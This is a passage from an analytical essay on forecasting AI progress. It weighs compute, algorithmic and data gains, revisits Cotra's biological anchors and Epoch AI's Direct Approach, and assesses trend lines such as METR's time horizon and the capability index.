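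The finding that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier relies heavily on GPT-4.5, the best model in the final period. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. In the regression, compute contributes 2.9 to this rise, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, minus 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute.

That compute figure, about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, is an outsider's estimate. If the true number was a tenth of it, compute's contribution under the same coefficients would be 2.1, still the largest of any factor, and the unexplained shortfall would shrink to 0.5. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute contributed most when they dropped the outside estimates. But they excluded reasoning models, so their result applies to an earlier way of building frontier models.

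### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with old and new methods. The oldest method was the LSTM, a neural network that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer, which largely replaced it after 2017, processes all the tokens in a passage together during training.

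They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a line to the best runs of each type. With *C* for training compute, the fits were

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its line is steeper. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*<sup>1.39</sup> (the exponent is 0.093/0.067), so the ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute grows as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies this ratio by about 2.4. In the paper's current version, the ratio was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. In the first version, it was 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

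Most of the other changes they tested made little difference. They reversed four later improvements to the Transformer, including its way of encoding word positions, and found almost the same slope. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from each change gives a total gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from switching to Transformers and correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on splitting compute between model size and data, two changes whose benefits depend on scale. The total equals a gain of 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023 and, on the same logarithmic scale, accounts for most of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate.

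The extrapolation is very long, because the largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and took around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude less than the budget in question. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP held fixed, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper gave a gain of over 20,000 times at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The higher compute level accounts for only about a factor of two of the difference from the new figure, so other revisions account for the rest.

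Researchers might also find better settings for LSTMs through a long series of careful runs, as they did for Transformers. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale over the range they cover, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage is in frontier models.

### What scale dependence does to the claim that compute dominates

If the benefit of an algorithm depends on compute, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The fitted lines above give the following reducible losses. The right-hand column is far outside the range of the experiments.

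| Architecture | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

If developers switch to the Transformer first and add compute later, the switch accounts for 12% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale and compute for 88%. If they add the compute first, the switch accounts for 37% and compute for 63%. Shapley values average the two orders and give compute about 75%. Compute's share is larger in either order, but these shares are a poor guide to how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing.

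Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers that case, using the first version of the paper. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but it would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and almost all of that slower improvement comes from the switch to Transformers.

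Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. The series involves no new inventions after the first model, so a forecaster who measures efficiency against an old baseline could mistake growth in compute for a series of new ideas.

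This helps a forecaster who uses compute alone, because efficiency gains from running existing algorithms at larger scale grow in a fixed ratio to compute. If compute growth slows, these gains slow immediately. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of the time horizon, they slow only after researchers have had less compute for experiments. But a forecast fitted to LSTMs alone would have missed the steeper trend that Transformers brought, and a compute trend fitted to Transformers could miss their successor in the same way.

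These experiments are too small to show "conclusively", as Cunningham and colleagues write, that one cannot simply multiply compute by algorithmic quality. They may also understate the effect. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from a mixture of experts as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7 times at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in one and 20 times at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in the other.

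### The case for better data

If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. In the review, Ho finds this hard to credit to algorithms, because the two models aren't very different in design. Ho suggests scale dependence and better data as possible explanations, and attributes the best argument for data to Beren Millidge, an AI researcher.

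Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now process their text heavily, generate much of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want models to perform. They also spend heavily on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. Ho adds an early example of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Similar methods may explain Microsoft's efficiency in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, because its small Phi models are trained largely on synthetic text.

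Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest data gave the same improvement as 12 times the compute, and the newest recipe gave the same improvement as 3.7 times the compute.

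These two gains multiply to 44, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, so the gains clearly overlapped. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, but effects that add in benchmark points need not multiply as compute savings. Data still contributed more, though the exact ratio depends on which improvement one counts first.

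The result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones may benefit more from having plenty of text. Forethought cites research in which filtering data helped small training runs but hurt sufficiently large ones. Many improvements to training recipes keep large runs stable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

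Other comparisons suggest smaller gains from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, at compute budgets of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. However, the study claimed a tenfold gain from its own new dataset. Ho also notes that some efficiency estimates remain very high despite attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

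*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks down the 600-fold fall in the cost of training a model to match GPT-2, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. It attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware. These four factors are mostly guesses, but if they are roughly right, data contributed more than any other factor without accounting for most of the improvement.

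Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Data explains this better than scale dependence does, because gains that depend on scale should have stalled, while developers could still improve their data. How long they can keep doing so is uncertain. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to what better filtering can extract from it. They did not test synthetic data or new material from human experts, which developers now use to get beyond that archive.

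## Forecasts from the compute needed and the compute available

Some forecasters estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, project how much developers will be able to use, and forecast its arrival for the year when the supply reaches the requirement. The growth rates of compute and efficiency determine how fast the gap closes, so an error in either rate can move the date by decades.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second and extended a graph of past computing power to predict that supercomputers would match it around 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, recounts that supercomputers reached this speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed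 at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Both men estimated the compute needed to run a mind but not the compute needed to train one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model" and when a developer could first afford to do so. A transformative model is a single model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

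Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough. But "the compute that trained the brain" could mean the compute used in one lifetime of learning or in all of evolution. She therefore used six interpretations, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The table is based on Epoch AI's guide to the report. The compute requirements assume the methods of 2020.

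| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network learns from feedback that takes between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A network has the brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
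| Medium-horizon network | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

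For the three network anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities. The first is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. She set this compute equal to the brain's. The second is the number of data points needed to train a network of that size, which she took from scaling laws. The third is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. Feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that runs a company. The horizon could be anywhere from one to a billion seconds, and Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

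Cotra made three assumptions about the supply side. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

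Under these assumptions, compute grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/2</sup> × 2<sup>1/2.5</sup>, or 1.87, each year after 2025. If efficiency doubles every two years, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.64 each year.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how this leads to a date. At Cotra's assumed price, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025. Better algorithms would by then have lowered the requirement from 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> to about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>, which leaves a gap of 13 million times. Closing it takes

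ln(1.3 × 10<sup>7</sup>) / ln 2.64 ≈ 17 years,

so the model becomes affordable in about 2042. The run would cost around $350 billion, close to the spending limit. Beyond that limit spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra put at 3% a year, so the long-horizon and evolution anchors come much later.

Combining all the anchors gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

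With the same anchors, other people's forecasts of compute supply gave very different dates. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar entered the median answers of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, into Cotra's model. In 2022, the superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. With these inputs, the model's median moved to about 2090. The superforecasters also expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a more expensive one had taken place by 2023.

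### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a way to derive the compute requirement without reference to the brain. It estimates how low a language model's loss must be before a judge can't tell the model's scientific writing from a scientist's. Convergence Analysis, a research group that wrote an explanation of the method, points out that it assumes a model indistinguishable from an expert is as competent as one.

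The calculation relies on the Chinchilla formula. The reducible loss, *L* − *E*, is also the average evidence, per token, that a text came from the model rather than from a person. A perfect judge who starts with even odds needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence to become 90% sure. Human judges use evidence less well, so Epoch AI multiplied the amount of text they would need by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53. In its simplest form, this gives

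tokens needed = 53 × 2.2 / (*L* − *E*)

Epoch AI used a threshold of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based loosely on the length of a scientific paper. A value in the middle of that range, 21,000 tokens, requires a reducible loss of 0.0055. With the constants Epoch AI used, reaching that loss takes about 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, which is within a factor of three of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Some of Epoch AI's own researchers later refitted the Chinchilla formula, and their version gives about 8 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth of the original estimate. Both versions were fitted to much the same experiments, on models of up to 16 billion parameters, but the forecast applies them to a model with about a quadrillion. The slowdown factor and the threshold are also largely guesses from an internal poll. Convergence Analysis tried other values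 that it did not find wildly implausible, and some moved the median date back by decades.

Epoch AI treated its result as an upper bound, since other methods may automate science with less compute than imitating scientists' text. It therefore took the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the requirement and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, and shrank it to five-sevenths of its size. This lowers a requirement of 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP to about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

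The resulting forecast had a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view. The median is more than two decades earlier than Cotra's, even though the unadjusted requirement was close to her most heavily weighted anchor. Much of the difference therefore comes from the downward adjustment and from faster assumed growth in supply. Epoch AI's initial rate for efficiency alone was 2.5 times a year, against at most 1.4 in Cotra's report.

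### Where the growth in compute came from

Developers can increase training compute by buying more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for leading models since 2018 and found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
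| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The factors multiply to 3.6 instead of 4.2 because data on some models are incomplete. Estimates of total growth also range from 3.6 to 5 times a year, depending on the period and the choice of models.

Getting more chips mostly requires spending more money, and spending was still rising quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to growing by a factor of 3.3 each year.

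OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have increased their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The three companies could grow faster because they started with a small part of the total, between 20% and 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their share was 25%, and their compute grows by a factor of 3.5 a year while the world's grows by 2.5, they would need every AI chip in the world by about 2029.

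### What could slow it

The length of training runs is likely to stop growing first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs of more than a year as unlikely under current conditions. At the measured rate, runs would lengthen from three months to a year in a little over three years. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the hardware used for it, which has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The world's stock of Nvidia chips has been growing at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.3 a year.

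Money may also run short. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox estimates that compute can keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and a similar amount on serving its models. Crox doubts that investors would pay for this unless AI seemed very close to human level. Investors could face that decision sooner, since Anthropic's spending would pass $600 billion a year by late 2028 if it continued to quadruple every year.

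Crox also gives rough physical limits for a single training run. Power becomes a serious constraint at around 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, chip production and data at around 10<sup>30</sup>, and delays in moving data within a data centre at around 10<sup>31</sup>. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the compute used in the largest run grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, starting from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at that date, it would reach the power limit by the end of 2029.

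These limits are harder to avoid because developers must plan new power stations three to five years ahead. The electricity available in 2030 therefore depends largely on decisions made by 2027, and if demand turns out higher than expected, money alone can't fix the shortage quickly. None of these limits would stop growth, but together they make a slowdown around 2030 more likely than not, unless chip production speeds up.

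### How the 2020 forecast scored

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, revisited Cotra's forecast. By then most forecasts for human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Alexander thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. To find the error in Cotra's forecast, he used figures Crox had collected from Epoch AI to update a later model by Tom Davidson, which adds AI-assisted research to Cotra's framework.

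Cotra's growth rates for spending and for the price of compute were close to the measured ones, but she had not modelled the length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated a factor of 3. With compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, effective compute was growing by a factor of 10.7.

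Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate, because researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative task as they can for a benchmark. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of her error and the original study for the rest. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and efficiency improves faster on hard ones. Erdil and Besiroglu's measurements of image recognition show the same pattern.

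This error can add about five years to a forecast. Suppose the requirement is ten orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, and compute grows 3.6 times a year. If efficiency grows at the measured rate of 3.0 times a year, the wait is 10 / log<sub>10</sub>(3.6 × 3.0), or 9.7 years. At the assumed rate, it is 14.9 years.

Five years explains only part of why Cotra's date now looks about two decades late. The rest comes from her compute forecast, which was better for the years up to 2025 than for the years after. Her assumptions implied a largest run of about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, over a thousand times the compute of GPT-3. This was close, as Grok-3 passed 10<sup>26</sup> early that year. But she also expected growth to slow to 1.87 times a year from then on, and the 2026 figures for spending and data centres show no such slowdown yet. The table shows how long it would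 take to close the same gap of ten orders of magnitude under each combination.

| Growth in compute | Efficiency grows 1.3× a year | Efficiency grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.87× a year (Cotra, after 2025) | 25.9 years | 13.4 years |
| 3.6× a year (measured) | 14.9 years | 9.7 years |

Correcting either rate removes 11 years or more from the original wait, so Alexander's emphasis on efficiency is only half right. The forecasts for spending and prices could each be close and still produce this result, because small yearly errors compound and the model left out longer runs. Run length was measured to grow 1.53 times a year, which alone accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between yearly growth factors of 1.87 and 3.6. Runs can't keep getting longer, so part of the slowdown Cotra expected may still happen.

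The forecast can also be rerun with the measured rates and Cotra's own anchors. If efficiency has tripled every year since the start of 2020, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in February 2025 was worth about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP at 2020 standards, already more than the lifetime anchor. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year, it passes the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium-horizon anchor around the start of 2031, the long-horizon anchor in 2033 and the evolution anchor in 2037. Over half of Cotra's weight lies at or below the medium-horizon anchor, so her requirements now imply a median of about 2031.

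This calculation is rough because it treats each anchor as a single number and assumes that efficiency tripled every year, which it may not have. It also ignores Cotra's limits on efficiency gains. She capped the gain for the medium-horizon anchor at a factor of 1,000, and applying that cap moves the date to about the end of 2034. Slower compute growth matters less. If compute had grown by a factor of only 2.4 a year since February 2025, the medium-horizon date would be 14 months later.

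### Whether anyone can know the requirement

Yudkowsky had objected to the method, whatever its inputs. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imagined dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. In it he says that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. He argues that forecasters can graph only the first of these, so Moravec learned nothing about when human-level AI would arrive, even though his forecast of computing power was almost exactly right.

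Yudkowsky also argues that evidence from biology can't establish how much compute human-level AI needs, because brains and computers use computation so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He sees no better reason to base a forecast on the number of operations a brain performs.

The strongest part of the argument, I think, concerns changes of method.

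Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a fixed way of building AI. Yudkowsky points out that if the compute requirement halves every two to three years, someone using only pre-Transformer techniques should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on LSTMs and Transformers support him. Their fitted lines imply that an LSTM would need over a thousand times as much compute as a Transformer at around GPT-2's scale, although this extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

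In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered that the forecast doesn't depend on developers using the method it describes. Once they can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody will probably do so or will already have found a cheaper way. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper bound on the date, and new methods can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. The bound holds only if brute force works, and he suspected it didn't. He expected the GPT design to stop improving at about the level people then imagined for GPT-4.

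That expectation has fared badly. Developers still train large neural networks by gradient descent, the method Cotra assumed, and their models now far surpass GPT-4. But they have also changed how they use compute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times more than the one before. It attributes much of the recent progress to letting models reason for longer when they answer, and considers this the kind of change that Yudkowsky had warned about. A commenter replies that such gains soon become too expensive to extend, so they matter less than the growth in training compute.

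Karnofsky's bound has not failed, since an early arrival is consistent with it, but for the same reason it is little help in estimating how early AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy also used the result to estimate a likely date. Cotra treated 2050 as a central estimate, reasoning that data shortages, testing and regulation could offset the chance of a method that needed less compute. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, partly because he thought that claims of early arrival carried a burden of proof. The bounding argument could not support planning around either median.

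*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* concludes that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. It objects particularly to the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Alexander had argued that this hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The post replies that a method that gives weight to such a figure deserves little trust elsewhere.

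The record so far partly supports each side. The growth of compute up to 2025 was predictable, and models trained with much more effective compute did become much more capable, as expected, but the date of transformative AI was not predictable. Yudkowsky said nobody could graph progress in algorithms or the compute that transformative AI would require. Progress in algorithms was the input that Cotra got most wrong. Cotra's estimate of the compute required remains untested, because no AI system has yet had effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. At measured growth rates, effective compute will pass most of Cotra's anchors by the mid-2030s. If it passes the long-horizon anchor and no transformative model has appeared, faster growth in effective compute will no longer be able to make the forecast correct.

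## Trend lines over time and how they have scored

A forecaster can use the date alone by finding a measure of capability that has risen along a straight line and assuming that the line will continue. This method doesn't require estimating how much compute human-level AI would need or when developers could afford it. The two measures forecasters rely on most, METR's time horizon and the ECI, began rising faster in 2024, so forecasts based on the older slopes were too low, though forecasts that the rise was about to level off have done worse.

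### How METR fits its line

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. GPT-2 would have scored zero on a test hard enough for a current model, so no single benchmark can track progress from one to the other. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR addressed this by using human working time as a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined 170 tasks. The easiest were 66 fragments of software work that take a person 30 seconds at most, and the hardest were research problems designed to take an expert eight hours.

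METR then runs two regressions. The first estimates each model's horizon *h* from its results on tasks that take people a time *t*:

P(success) = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. The second regression uses only models that set a record when they came out:

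log *h* = *a* + *b* × release date

The doubling time is ln 2 / *b*. In the original data, this line accounted for 98% of the variation in log horizons.

The choice of a 50% success rate affects how fast progress looks. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4<sup>−1/*β*</sup>, which depends on *β* as well as *h*. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In November, less than four months later, Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% horizon to 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes.

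### What happened to the doubling time

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Revised tasks (January 2026), since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| New tasks (November 2026) | 3.6 months | 10× |

Starting the line later makes it steeper, as one would expect if growth had sped up. But the 3.6-month figure Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is about 110 days, slower than the 89 days METR had already measured for the period since 2024. Although the comparison is rough because the tasks differ, the table doesn't show a trend that keeps getting faster.

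The January revision also shows how much the slope depends on the tasks. METR changed its task set without setting out to change the trend, but its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take them.

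Those estimates matter more for the horizons than for the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

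The slope usually matters more for a forecast date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November pace. Going from the 27-hour horizon METR reported in November to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take nine months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 18 months if they double every seven.

### The capability index

The ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale without using human times. Ho and colleagues assume that a model with capability *C* will get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

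score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50%. The slope *α* is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. Ho and colleagues chose the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took different tests can still be compared, because other models took both. Adding the same constant to every *C* and *D* would not change the predictions, so they set one benchmark's difficulty to zero.

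The formula doesn't include dates or compute, so it doesn't require capability to rise steadily. But the best models' scores rose almost in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. Capability predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon well, with an *R*² of 0.85. Based on that relationship, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

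Two line segments fit the index better than a single straight line. Epoch AI fitted them to the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025, and in the best fit the segments met on 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 (a 90% interval), and the date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

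The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good. Two line segments fit better than a single line in 80–90% of the resampled datasets, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and METR's time horizons show a similar bend later in 2024. The evidence for a sudden break is weaker, because Epoch AI did not compare its two segments with a smooth curve. Ho and colleagues also ran their own test for accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and it wrongly detected one 38% of the time.

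*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. The same models improve linearly on the ECI and exponentially on METR's scale, so the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" partly reflects the choice of scale. This matters less to someone forecasting scores on a particular scale than to someone who wants to know whether AI progress is accelerating in some deeper sense.

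### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested how well a straight line through the data available at the start of September 2024 would have predicted the following year's progress. It slightly underestimated that progress. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date for the forecast, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model.

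The miss was small partly because the data up to September already included some of the faster growth. Extending the old slope from April 2024 would have given a forecast that was 7 points too low after one year and 12 points too low by the end of 2025. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that means underestimating the time horizon by a factor of 2.7 after one year and about 5 by the end of 2025.

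Extending the new slope has worked much better so far. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 figures, which show the index rising 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. Both are close to the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI had measured by the end of 2025. At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, not far from METR's 3.6.

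Whether there has been a second speed-up depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Forecasters who extrapolate trends over time would learn of such a change late if they had no access to those models.

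### Date against compute

Few researchers have compared release date with compute as a predictor on the same data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did so in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the groups before it.

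Two of the six methods predict a benchmark score directly from date or compute, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then use a curve to convert that measure into a score. One measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other is the first principal component of the benchmark scores, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

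| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date predicted the best models' scores better than compute did whenever the forecasting method had an intermediate step. The result reverses when predicting the scores of all models. There, a curve fitted to compute had an error of 10.2 points, and one fitted to the date had an error of 14.6. Developers release small and large models in the same month, so the date is a poor guide to any particular model's score. The best model of the month, however, reflects progress up to then in both compute and AI methods, and the compute figure leaves out the methods.

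The ranking is uncertain because few models set records and some of the test periods lasted only two months. For the same reasons, the results are little guide to forecasts several years out. Pimpale and colleagues also had a practical reason to prefer the date over training compute, which companies no longer publish for most leading models.

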